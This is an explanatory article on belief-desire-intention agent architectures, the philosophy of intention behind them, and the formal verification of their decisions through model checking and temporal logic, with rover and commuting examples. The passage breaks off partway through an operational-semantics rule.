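# Belief-desire-intention agents and the formal verification of their decisions

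## What is a belief-desire-intention agent, and what does verifying one mean?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is supposed to bring about and what it has committed to doing. Engineers have built such programs since the 1980s, many of them for machines that must act in changing surroundings without constant supervision, such as spacecraft, aircraft and robots. Because the agent's reasons for acting are stored as data and people write out its options in advance, a computer can check whether any decision the agent could take, within a stated model of its surroundings, breaks a given rule. This is hard to do with most decision-making software. Formally verifying an agent means running such a check, or proving the same result mathematically, with the rule written in logic.

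### A rover with two plans

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis uses a very simple example of an agent that controls a rover. Other software reduces the sensor data to two yes-or-no statements, `obstacle` and `path`, and the agent has two rules: if it believes there is an obstacle, stop; if it believes there is a path, follow it. The agent sends the corresponding command to a separate control system, which carries it out.

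A belief is a statement that the agent stores and treats as true. Once `obstacle` is stored, the agent acts on it, even if a sensor detected only a shadow. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because the stored information gives only the likely state of the surroundings. It also rests on assumptions, for instance about a sensor's accuracy, that sometimes fail.

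The two-rule rover has no purpose beyond its rules, so we can give it a job from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), in which a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste drums, takes a radiation reading at each waypoint and avoids high-radiation areas if it can. Taking the readings and avoiding the radiation are desires, which are states of affairs that the program is meant to bring about. Desires can conflict, for example when a waypoint lies in a high-radiation area. A goal is a desire that the agent is actively pursuing, such as reaching waypoint B.

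To reach its goals, the agent uses plans that a programmer has written beforehand. Each plan has a triggering event, a context condition and a body. The triggering event, typically the arrival of a new belief or goal, causes the agent to consider the plan. The context condition is a test of the agent's beliefs and goals that must pass before the agent may use the plan. The body is a list of steps, which can be actions, changes to beliefs, or further goals that need plans of their own. For the rover's path-following plan, the triggering event is the arrival of the belief `path`, the context condition might be that the agent does not believe `obstacle`, and the body is a single command.

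An intention is a course of action to which the agent has committed. In most implementations it is a stack of partly executed plans: the plan for reaching waypoint B goes on the stack, and if one of its steps sets up a smaller goal, the plan for that goal goes on top. Suppose the rover is on its way from A to B when it forms the belief that something blocks the route. In the example from Luckcuck and colleagues it abandons B and heads for C. The intention has changed, while the desire to take readings has not. (Usage varies a little. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, apply "intention" to the adopted desire itself, but they add that pursuing one typically means having selected a plan for execution.)

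A working agent can be smaller still. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a four-wheeled inspection robot a safety agent with one plan, written in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

The triggering event is the arrival of the belief `too_close`, marked by the plus sign. The braces contain the context condition, which is always true here. The body, after the arrow, sends the stop command and then records the belief `stopped`. Code outside the agent supplies `too_close` whenever the smallest reading from the laser scanner falls below five centimetres.

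### Mental words for data structures

The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" come from everyday explanations of action, which philosophers call folk psychology. For example, someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The computational definitions are much less demanding. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues point out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a belief can be the value of a variable or an entry in a database, a goal can also be the value of a variable, and intentions can be a set of running threads that the system can interrupt.

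Shoham (1993) writes in *Agent-oriented programming* that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", meaning that a component is an agent because somebody has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. One could coherently describe a light switch as an obliging agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want current, but this adds nothing to the simpler mechanical account everyone already has. Shoham therefore sets three conditions for using a mental term. There should be a precise theory of the term that roughly fits its ordinary sense, the component should demonstrably obey that theory, and the theory should contribute substantially to designing or analysing the machine. Otherwise, the term is no more informative than an arbitrary label such as "F112".

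"The rover believes there is an obstacle" is an exact test on the contents of the program's memory, and a verification tool can evaluate it at any moment of a run. This does not require the rover to have a human mind, and the people who build these agents do not claim that it has one.

### Checking every decision

The main technique is model checking, which automatically examines every reachable state of a model to see whether a property always holds. A state consists of everything that affects what the system can do next. For the rover, that is its current beliefs, its intentions and the last command it sent. A run is a sequence of states, and a property is a requirement written in logic so that a tool can check it.

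An example of a property to verify is "always, if the rover believes there is an obstacle, it stops". Two yes-or-no statements give four combinations, and the outcome depends on which plan the programmer ranked first.

| What the rover believes | Plans that fit | Stop plan ranked first | Path plan ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | None | No command | No command |
| Obstacle, no path | Stop | Stops | Stops |
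| No obstacle, path | Follow | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Both | Stops | Follows the path |

When the rover does not believe there is an obstacle, the property holds trivially. When it believes in an obstacle but not in a path, only the stop plan applies. The property can fail only when the rover believes in both. If the path plan ranks first, the rover then drives on towards an obstacle it believes is there. A model checker would report that run, with the rover's beliefs and the resulting command, as a counterexample, and the programmer can follow it step by step to the mistake. According to Dennis, the method typically detects errors of this sort, where priorities are wrong for situations in which several things happen at once. The programmer can either swap the order of the plans or give the path plan the context condition suggested earlier ("the agent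 does not believe `obstacle`"), which makes the order irrelevant.

Four cases are enough only because the agent receives so little information. A rover can encounter endlessly varied scenes, but a high-level agent rarely bases its choice on the exact value of a sensor. Other software reports whether a value has crossed a threshold. The rover's beliefs may change at every turn, so there are infinitely many possible runs, but they all pass through a finite set of states. The checker can stop once every further step leads to a state it has already examined. The number of combinations still grows quickly, because *n* independent yes-or-no statements give 2ⁿ combinations at each turn, or 1,024 for ten statements.

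To make "always" precise, researchers commonly use linear temporal logic, or LTL, a logic for statements about a run over time. Write a run as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The formula □p, "always p", holds at position i if p is true at i and at every later position. The formula ◇p, "eventually p", holds at i if p is true at i or at some later position. A program satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the start of every possible run. For agents, researchers add an operator B for belief, so that B obstacle is true in exactly those states where `obstacle` is in the agent's store. The rover's property becomes

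□(B obstacle → ◇stop)

where "stop" is true when the agent issues the stop command. The "eventually" allows for the moment that passes between forming the belief and sending the command.

Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, show how a tool checks such a formula, using a small program that sets x at random to 1, 2, 3 or 4 and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The property is ◇(x = 2). The tool negates it to get □(x ≠ 2), "x is never 2", and searches for a run of the program that satisfies the negation. The possible runs are 2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2. All of them reach 2, so no run satisfies the negation and the property holds. A run that satisfied the negation would have been a counterexample. In the standard method, the tool represents both the program and the negated formula as Büchi automata, which are finite machines that accept infinite sequences, and checks that no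 sequence is accepted by both.

"The rover never chooses to follow the path while it believes there is an obstacle" is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. A finite part of a run can refute it by showing one wrong decision. The formula with ◇stop is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can refute it, because the rover might still stop later. A counterexample must be an infinite run, which a checker presents as a loop where the beliefs `obstacle` and `path` persist and the faulty rover chooses the path every time.

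Liveness properties of this form also set no deadline, which matters for a robot. The written requirement in *Safe-ROS* was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues used the BDI model checker AJPF, which cannot express explicit timing, so they verified □(B too_close → ◇B stopped) instead. This formula, which they acknowledged was an approximation, would also hold for an agent that took ten minutes over the same steps.

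In testing, by contrast, engineers run the system in situations they have chosen and watch what it does. The faulty rover would pass a thousand test drives if no obstacle ever turned up on a visible path. Exhaustive checking covers that combination even if nobody thought to test it. But it covers only what is in the model, whereas a test involves the actual scanner, motors and floor. Fisher and Dennis therefore reserve formal verification for the agent, typically use testing for the control system, and simulate the whole system. Benjumea and colleagues also ran physical trials in which they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions and shifted them while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, which is some evidence of how it would behave in other trials.

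### Deciding, believing and stopping

Whether a rover actually stops short of a drum depends on the answers to three separate questions:

- Does the agent decide correctly, given its beliefs?
- Are its beliefs true?
- Does the machine carry out the decision?

Model checking the agent verifies only its decisions. Fisher and Dennis are explicit that they verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, not what effect it has on the world. A rover with a blocked sensor never forms the belief `obstacle`, so it satisfies □(B obstacle → ◇stop) on every run, yet it can drive straight into the drum. A rover with sound beliefs and a verified agent can also hit the drum if its brakes fail. The proof is still correct in both cases. Separating decisions from their effects also helps to diagnose failures, since a program that steers at an obstacle it believes is there needs new plans, while one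 that steers at an obstacle it hasn't detected needs better perception.

The one-plan agent in *Safe-ROS* shows how wide the gap between an agent's beliefs and the world can be. Its verified property ends in the belief `stopped`, which the plan itself records directly after sending the command, so the formula can hold even if the wheels are still turning. Benjumea and colleagues addressed part of this gap separately, with a small program between the navigation software and the motors that replaces every velocity command with zero after a stop signal. They modelled the program's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the replacement always happens. They relied on testing for the sensors and the physical robot. They also note that a robot that has stopped may still be unsafe, since it may have stopped beside a hazard.

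### From the 1980s to the present

The principles of the architecture date from the mid-1980s, when Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described the Procedural Reasoning System (1986) and the philosopher Michael Bratman published the theory of human intention (1987) on which the rationale for BDI agents rests. Rao and Georgeff proposed model checking for such agents in 1993, and by 1995 they could list applications in space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications and air-combat modelling, along with an air traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. Rao's language AgentSpeak(L) followed in 1996. Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of the language, had a textbook by 2007, *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak using Jason* by Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge, which presents both the language and the architecture behind it. Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published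 their account of AJPF in 2012 and went on to verify agents for unmanned aircraft, satellites and vehicle convoys. More recent work often combines BDI agents with machine learning; Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year. Model checking has also spread to agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a state in such a model may record the agent's memory and its history of tool calls.

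## Why give a program intentions at all?

In principle, a rover could manage without intentions by using its beliefs and desires to compare every possible next action at every moment and choose the best one. The argument for also storing intentions, or commitments, began as a theory about people, which researchers then turned into a design for machines with limited time to decide.

### Bratman's argument

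When Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987, most philosophical theories explained intention entirely by desire and belief. On that view, a person who intends to visit the library at noon wants to go more than they want to do anything else, and believes that some available action will get them there. Bratman treated intentions as a separate kind of state and as elements of partial plans, which people adopt and then reason from.

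One of Bratman's examples is a visit to a library called Tanner. Someone may want to go there at noon more than she wants anything else and still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off for a concert. Once she intends to go to the library, she has settled the matter. She doesn't reopen the question unless something relevant comes up, she works out which bus to take, and she stops considering the concert because she cannot do both. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman also pointed out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Those desires and beliefs don't favor the chosen option over the others, so they cannot by themselves explain why the person goes on to plan around it.

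Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view. He analyses an intention as a desire combined with a belief that some behaviour, in some situation, would make the desired thing more likely. The pair must also be ready to cause that behaviour, without further reasoning, once the person believes the situation has arrived. On his account, intentions are stable because most mental states persist until something disturbs them. Beliefs about one's own future rule out incompatible options, so a man who predicts at eight that he will go to Tanner at noon makes no other plans for noon, even if he has no wish to go yet. People look for means to what they intend because desires direct attention to whatever would satisfy them. Sinhababu also describes a case that is awkward for Bratman's theory. A woman resolves to leave her boyfriend, knowing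 exactly how he will plead, and changes her mind when he does. She has learned nothing new, but seeing him has strengthened a competing desire.

Bratman's defenders can answer that resistance to reconsideration is only a tendency, and that Sinhababu's definition relies heavily on the phrase "without further reasoning". A desire that would lead to action without further reasoning is a desire about a settled question, and Bratman's complaint was that even a predominant desire can leave the question open. In any case, the dispute is about what human intentions consist of, while a programmer cares whether a stored commitment is useful. Sinhababu accepts that engineers can build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires.

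### A design for limited time

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that an agent with limited time to reason benefits from committing to plans. The ideal agent of decision theory computes, at each instant, which available action has the highest expected utility. Real agents need time for that computation, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their starting assumptions. The paper proposes the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA), in which an agent's existing plans limit how much it has to think about.

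The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, a library of recipes and the plans it has adopted. An adopted plan can be partial. For example, the agent may decide to buy a book and leave open how to pay. This keeps options available, since the agent can still spend all its cash at lunch, which a plan to buy the book with cash would rule out. A component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in partial plans, while an opportunity analyser proposes new options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter blocks any proposal that conflicts with the existing plans. The agent then weighs the remaining options and adds the result to its plans. The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than the weighing, so Bratman and colleagues suggest simple tests, such as whether two actions overlap in time. They accept that a fast filter may wrongly block some options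 and wrongly let others through.

An agent that never considered blocked options would carry on with its plans even in an emergency. IRMA therefore has a filter override, which specifies conditions under which the agent weighs a blocked option against the intention it conflicts with.

It is hard to choose the conditions under which an agent should reconsider an intention. Bratman and colleagues imagine a repair robot, Rosie, that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing the tube. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning the contrast up is far cheaper. If Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, a long comparison of repair and replacement may not be worth the effort. If there is a slightly better spare tube on site, Rosie should ignore it only when comparing the tubes would hold up other jobs. No override can get every such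 case right. Bratman and colleagues remark that an agent that reconsidered exactly when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. In practice, making Rosie less likely to waste time reconsidering makes it more likely to miss a good opportunity, and vice versa.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where a robot moves around collecting points. The points appear, vanish and change value while the robot moves and plans, so no plan stays good for long. Kinny and Georgeff varied the speed of these changes and measured how efficiently the robot collected points.

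In a panel discussion published with colleagues, Georgeff compared three policies. A "cautious" robot replanned at every change. A "bold" robot committed to its plan and replanned only at crucial times. A third robot, which he likened to conventional software, never replanned. When the grid changed slowly, never replanning was more efficient than replanning at every change, but it quickly became worse as the grid sped up. Georgeff concluded that an agent should commit to its plans and reconsider them at crucial moments, as the bold robot did.

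This supports the IRMA design, with some qualifications. Georgeff equates the cautious policy with classical decision theory, but a decision theorist can treat thinking as an action and weigh the time it takes, and Bratman and colleagues cite researchers who were already doing so in the 1980s. An agent designed this way would not replan at every change. The advantage of commitment must also shrink as planning gets faster, since a robot that could plan instantly would lose nothing by replanning. Somebody still has to specify which moments are crucial, which is again the problem of setting the override conditions. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, accepts that commitment makes an agent somewhat irrational, but defends it as useful to agents with limited resources.

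### Two logics of intention

To prove anything about committed agents, researchers needed an exact definition of commitment. The two best-known theories use possible worlds. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and has it as a goal if it is true in every world the agent has chosen to aim for.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), have no basic operator for intention and build it out of belief and goals. Each of their worlds is a single line of events. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the central definition, that of a persistent goal, which in slightly simplified notation is

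P-GOAL(φ) ≡ GOAL(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬GOAL(LATER φ))

An agent has a persistent goal φ if it has the goal that φ will be true later, believes that φ is false now, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it. The condition about belief excludes doing the action by accident.

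*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) makes intention a basic operator alongside belief and goal. Each possible world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The agent considers several trees possible because it doesn't know everything about its situation, and the branches within a tree represent the choices open to it. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. Every tree the agent considers possible must contain a smaller tree of futures the agent wants, and this must contain a tree of futures it has committed to. The agent can therefore intend only what it believes it could achieve.

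Separate axioms, called commitment strategies, govern how long an intention lasts. The axiom for single-minded commitment is

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

Here U means "until". If the agent intends that φ will come about, on every branch it keeps this intention until it believes φ or no longer believes φ is possible. The other two strategies differ only in the condition after U.

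| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | A rover heading for waypoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying, and never accepts that B is out of reach |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Gives up if it learns that a fallen drum has sealed B off |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Also gives up if it no longer has the goal of reaching B |

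Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent must then eventually believe that it has succeeded, because blind commitment gives it no other way to drop the intention. If its beliefs are true, it has succeeded. They concede that this condition is hard for real agents to meet, since it requires true beliefs about the future.

Strangely, the proof doesn't require the agent to do anything. Rao and Georgeff point this out and add a stronger theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so. Creel and colleagues report that Singh raised the same objection to Cohen and Levesque. Under their assumptions, an agent with a persistent goal for something wildly improbable will get it, provided its beliefs about it are correct and it never comes to think it impossible. Singh also noticed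 that their agents cannot intentionally perform the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe the thing is not yet done. Creel and colleagues fix this by tying each action to an expected outcome. For example, a lumberjack's second stroke is meant to make a deeper cut than the first.

### Intending the filling without the pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. If she also intended the pain, then by Bratman's account she would look for ways to ensure it and would reject a painkiller as incompatible with her plans. A theory of intention should allow her to expect the pain without intending it, so that she can take the painkiller.

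In a logic of possible worlds, it is difficult to make a filling a dental patient's goal without making the pain a goal too. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to aim only for worlds it considers possible. In every world the patient considers possible, the filling brings pain. She aims only for worlds with the filling, so all of those contain the pain as well, which makes it a goal.

Cohen and Levesque reply that the goal of pain need not be persistent. Suppose the patient learns in the waiting room that the dentist has a new anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain and drops it as a goal, although she believes neither that it has happened nor that it never will. By definition, a persistent goal cannot be dropped this way, so she never intended the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she changes her mind at some point, and that a patient who keeps believing fillings hurt is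 still committed to the pain. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problem remains in their revised theory too.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, every world that the patient considers possible must contain a world she aims for, but she may also aim for worlds that match none of those she considers possible. In one of these extra worlds, she has the filling and feels no pain. Since a goal must hold in all the worlds she aims for, the pain is not a goal, however firmly she expects it. The same construction works for intentions. It gives the right answer, but it lets her aim partly at worlds she believes to be impossible. It also works only if she believes that the filling will bring pain without intending that it should. If she *intends* both the filling and that a filling should bring pain, then she intends the pain.

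### From the logics to running programs

No program could fully satisfy these theories. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, for example, an agent believes and intends every logical truth, however complicated. They wrote in 1995 that theories and implementations had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them", and set out to join the two.

A year later, when he introduced the programming language AgentSpeak(L), Rao still saw a large gap, which he attributed mainly to the complexity of theorem proving and model checking in such expressive logics. Implementers had therefore treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead of logical operators. Rao started with a language that could run and formalised its behaviour, but this did not guarantee that programs would obey the commitment axioms. A single-minded agent must keep an intention until it believes that it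 has succeeded or cannot succeed, whereas AgentSpeak(L) allows an agent to drop a whole intention in other circumstances.

In practice, too, BDI programs need not follow Bratman's theory. Martha Pollack, one of IRMA's designers, stressed in the panel discussion with Georgeff that the Procedural Reasoning System lets each application's designer decide how intentions affect reasoning, so a program can have a store labelled "intentions" and never use it to filter options. A program can also behave like a committed agent without using that label. Milind Tambe, another panellist, observed that in Soar, an architecture inspired by cognitive psychology, a selected operator limits which further options the agent considers and stays in place until its termination conditions hold. Researchers who later verified BDI programs mostly worked with the data structures, and used the much simpler belief operator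 B from the rover example.

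## How does such an agent choose its next step?

A BDI agent chooses its next step mostly by looking up plans that someone has already written. When something happens, it finds the plans in its library for that kind of event, keeps those that fit its current beliefs, picks one and executes a step. Then it checks for new events and repeats this loop, which is called the reasoning cycle.

### Three ways home

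*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) illustrates the cycle with an agent that has three plans for getting home, all triggered by the same event, the arrival of the goal "go home".

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A, train | A train is imminent | Walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch the train; walk home |
| B, bicycle | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
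| C, bus | Always true | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

Suppose the agent receives the goal while it believes that a train is due soon, that it is raining and that it has a bicycle. It first collects the relevant plans, those whose triggering event matches the goal, and here all three do. It then tests their context conditions to find the applicable plans. The train plan passes, the bicycle plan fails because of the rain, and the bus plan passes because its condition is always true. The agent selects one of the two applicable plans, say the train plan, and starts a new intention with it. It then executes the plan's first step, walking to the station.

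At the station the agent learns that trains are delayed. The second step of the train plan, checking that the train is on time, therefore fails, and so does the plan. The agent still has the goal of going home, so it again tests the context conditions of the plans it has not yet tried. It is still raining, so only the bus plan remains.

For example, suppose the goal "catch the bus" has its own plan, D, which is to wait for the bus and ride it. The agent puts D on top of the bus plan in its stack and returns to the bus plan when D is finished.

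| What has just happened | Beliefs | Intention stack, top plan first |
|---|---|---|
| The goal "go home" arrives | Train imminent, raining, have bicycle | Empty |
| The agent selects plan A | Train imminent, raining, have bicycle | A: walk to station, check train, catch train, walk home |
| It walks to the station | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | A: check train, catch train, walk home |
| The check fails, and so does A | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | Empty; the goal remains, with A marked as tried |
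| The agent selects plan C | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | C: walk to stop, check buses, catch bus, walk home |
| It walks to the bus stop | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | C: check buses, catch bus, walk home |
| The check succeeds | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | C: catch bus, walk home |
| The agent selects plan D for "catch bus" | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | D: wait, ride; C: catch bus, walk home |
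| The bus arrives | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | D: ride; C: catch bus, walk home |
| The agent rides the bus, which completes D | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | C: walk home |
| It walks home, which completes C | Train delayed, raining, have bicycle | Empty; the goal has succeeded |

"Catch bus" stays in plan C until D has succeeded, so the agent still has a record of the goal if D fails.

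Plans can also contain variables. If the bus plan worked for any nearby stop and the agent knew of two, matching would produce two instances of the plan, and the agent would choose between them as if they were separate plans.

Agents often have several intentions at once. If a message arrives while the agent is on its way to the bus stop, it can start a second intention to answer it. In each cycle, a Jason agent handles one event and performs one action, so it must also choose which intention to advance (*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, 2016).

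### When a plan fails

BDI systems most commonly handle failure by trying another applicable plan. A goal fails only when no untried applicable plan is left, and then the plan that contains the goal fails too. If no bus came and the agent had no other plan for catching one, the bus plan would fail and the agent would look for another way home.

When a plan fails, an interpreter can either test the context conditions again or keep the list of applicable plans it made when the goal arrived. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's cases, an agent sets off for the bus in the rain, with no train due, and finds that there is a bus strike. By then the rain has stopped, so the agent can cycle home if it tests the conditions again, but it gives up if it relies on its old list, which contained only the bus plan.

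This resembles backtracking in a search, except that a BDI agent cannot undo its actions. When the train plan fails, the agent is at the station and its next plan has to start from there. A carelessly written context condition can then make an unworkable plan applicable. The bicycle plan checks whether the agent has a bicycle but not where it is. If the rain stopped while the agent was at the station, that plan would become applicable even if the bicycle was back at the office.

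Some languages handle failure differently. Jason generates a failure event, for which the programmer can write a plan, such as phoning a friend for a lift. Two related languages, 3APL and its successor 2APL, let the programmer write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield consider Jason's method more flexible than automatic retrying, but it leaves the programmer to specify what happens after a failure. (Jason also has a short pattern that reproduces the usual retrying.)

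A plan can succeed and still be incorrect. Winikoff and Cranefield imagine a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green, which is dangerous even though each action succeeds. Conversely, an agent that must route cars across a bridge should fail if an accident has blocked the bridge. Testers therefore need a separate specification of correct behaviour, and failure handling gives them many more behaviours to check against it.

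### The Procedural Reasoning System

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), the common ancestor of these languages, has much the same cycle, but its agents can also use plans to choose between plans. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes a version built to handle faults in the space shuttle's thrusters.

PRS keeps its beliefs in a database of logical statements. Some are permanent, such as how the parts of a fuel system connect, and others are current observations. A goal can be to achieve a condition, to maintain it or to test whether it holds. Each plan, called a Knowledge Area, is a procedure with an invocation condition and a body. The body is a graph in which each arc represents a subgoal, and the agent completes the procedure by achieving every subgoal along some path from the start to an end point. Unlike a simple list of steps, the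 graph can contain branches and loops.

PRS stores the procedures it has adopted in the intention structure, which also records which intentions must wait for others. For example, one intention might be on hold until the pressure in a fuel tank falls, while another has just set the goal of connecting two subsystems. A third might be a procedure for choosing how to make the connection.

An interpreter runs the cycle. To find applicable procedures, it only matches their invocation conditions against the current beliefs and goals, without drawing further conclusions from them. This keeps matching fast enough for Georgeff and Ingrand to calculate how long PRS can take to notice an event. Suppose that no basic action takes longer than p seconds, that at most n events arrive per second, and that finding the procedures for one event takes at most t seconds. During a cycle of R seconds, at most nR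 events arrive. The agent therefore needs at most p seconds for acting and nRt seconds for matching, and solving R = p + nRt gives

R = p / (1 − nt)

If p and t are both 0.1 seconds and five events arrive per second, PRS notices each event within 0.2 seconds. As the rate approaches ten per second, the bound grows without limit. The formula covers only the time to notice an event, and the agent may need longer to decide how to respond.

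PRS makes such decisions with metalevel procedures, which have the same form as other procedures but operate on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, explain how the interpreter brings them in. Applied to the agent on its way home, the method would work like this:

1. PRS finds that the train and bus plans are applicable, and stores this fact as a new belief.
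2. The new belief triggers a metalevel procedure for picking the fastest of several plans.
3. PRS stores the fact that this procedure is applicable, and checks whether that triggers anything else, such as a procedure for choosing between metelevel procedures.
4. Once nothing further applies, PRS picks at random from the last set it found. Here the set contains only the metalevel procedure, which runs and chooses the train.

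Without the metalevel procedure, PRS would choose at random between the train and the bus. New events can interrupt a metalevel procedure like any other, so PRS continues to detect them however long it deliberates. A designer can make an agent more cautious or bolder by varying how readily the agent uses these procedures.

By default, PRS also keeps to its chosen way of achieving a goal unless that way fails, even if a better one becomes available. It tries each applicable instance of a procedure once and drops the goal when all of them have failed. Cohen and Levesque's theory, by contrast, allows an agent to give up a persistent goal only if it believes that the goal is impossible. Georgeff and Ingrand rejected this as the main rule because a system rarely knows enough to prove that a goal is impossible. They accepted that retrying a failed procedure might work, but an agent usually can't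 tell when it would, and might keep retrying forever. Metalevel procedures can override all these defaults.

### From PRS to Gwendolen

The later systems kept most of this design but changed how programmers write agents and how much control they have over the cycle.

| System | What it is | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| dMARS, mid-1990s | The Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System, from the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute | A second-generation PRS for applications with many agents |
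| AgentSpeak(L), 1996 | A small logic-based language | Reduces PRS to its essentials; selection functions make the choices |
| JACK, late 1990s | A commercial extension of Java | Mixes plans with ordinary Java code; offers a choice of failure handling |
| Jason, 2000s | An interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak | Adds failure events and communication between agents |
| GOAL | A language centred on explicit goals | Selects directly from beliefs and goals, without a separate choice of intention |
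| Gwendolen | A language designed for verification | Works with a model checker that runs the agent's program |

In AgentSpeak notation, the bicycle plan would be

`+!go_home : not raining & have_bicycle <- cycle_home.`

The plus sign and exclamation mark mean that the agent has a new goal to achieve. A question mark would stand for a test goal, for which the agent looks something up in its beliefs. The goal fails if it isn't there. AgentSpeak's interpreter uses three selection functions to choose an event, an applicable plan and an intention. The programmer defines these functions in advance, and they normally stay the same throughout a run, whereas a PRS agent can use different metalevel procedures as its situation changes.

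JACK kept metalevel plans and let programmers adjust much of the cycle. Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Agent Manual* (2005) distinguishes "normal" events from "BDI" events. A normal event fails if its plan fails, but for a BDI event the agent can try other plans. A separate setting determines whether the agent recalculates which plans are applicable before trying another. A programmer can therefore have an agent keep trying different plans to get home but make only one attempt to answer a message.

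Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge considered the original AgentSpeak too abstract for developing practical systems. One of its limitations is how it handles goals. *Planning in BDI agents* explains that in many BDI languages, an agent assumes it has accomplished a goal once it has executed the whole plan. An agent that got off at the wrong stop and walked to the wrong house would then assume it was home. Hübner and colleagues show how Jason programmers can use patterns of plans to express goals as conditions that must come true. In the simplest case, the programmer ends the plan with the test goal `?at_home`, so the plan fails unless the agent believes it is home.

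In GOAL, an agent chooses its next action directly from its beliefs and goals. *Towards a Goal-oriented Agent-based Simulation framework for High-Performance Computing* (2019) takes the same approach, on the grounds that selecting an intention first would restrict an agent to one goal at a time. That may be true of the theoretical model, but Jason agents can hold several intentions and alternate between them.

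Gwendolen is part of the Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) framework, which also includes the model checker AJPF. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) describes how Gwendolen agents request actions from a surrounding Java program, which carries them out. The language has limited means of representing how long an action takes. A plan that sends a rover to waypoint B can include a "wait for" step, which suspends the intention until the agent believes the rover has arrived.

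Despite these differences, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes programs in AgentSpeak, Jason, GOAL, Gwendolen and several other languages as sets of beliefs, goals and plans. Researchers are still extending such languages, for instance in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026).

### Writing the cycle as rules

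Proving anything about an agent program requires an exact account of what the interpreter will do with it. A formal operational semantics provides this through rules that define which steps the interpreter can take from any configuration (a complete description of the agent at one moment).

Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, write an AgentSpeak configuration as ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩. The agent program ag contains the beliefs and plans, and C contains the current intentions, unhandled events and actions awaiting execution. M holds messages, T holds temporary information for the current cycle, and s is the stage that the cycle has reached. The rule for selecting a plan is

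```
             S_Ap(T_Ap) = (p, θ)
──────────────────────────────────────────────
⟨ag, C, M, T, SelAppl⟩ → ⟨ag, C, M, T′, AddIM⟩

where T′_ρ = (p, θ)
```

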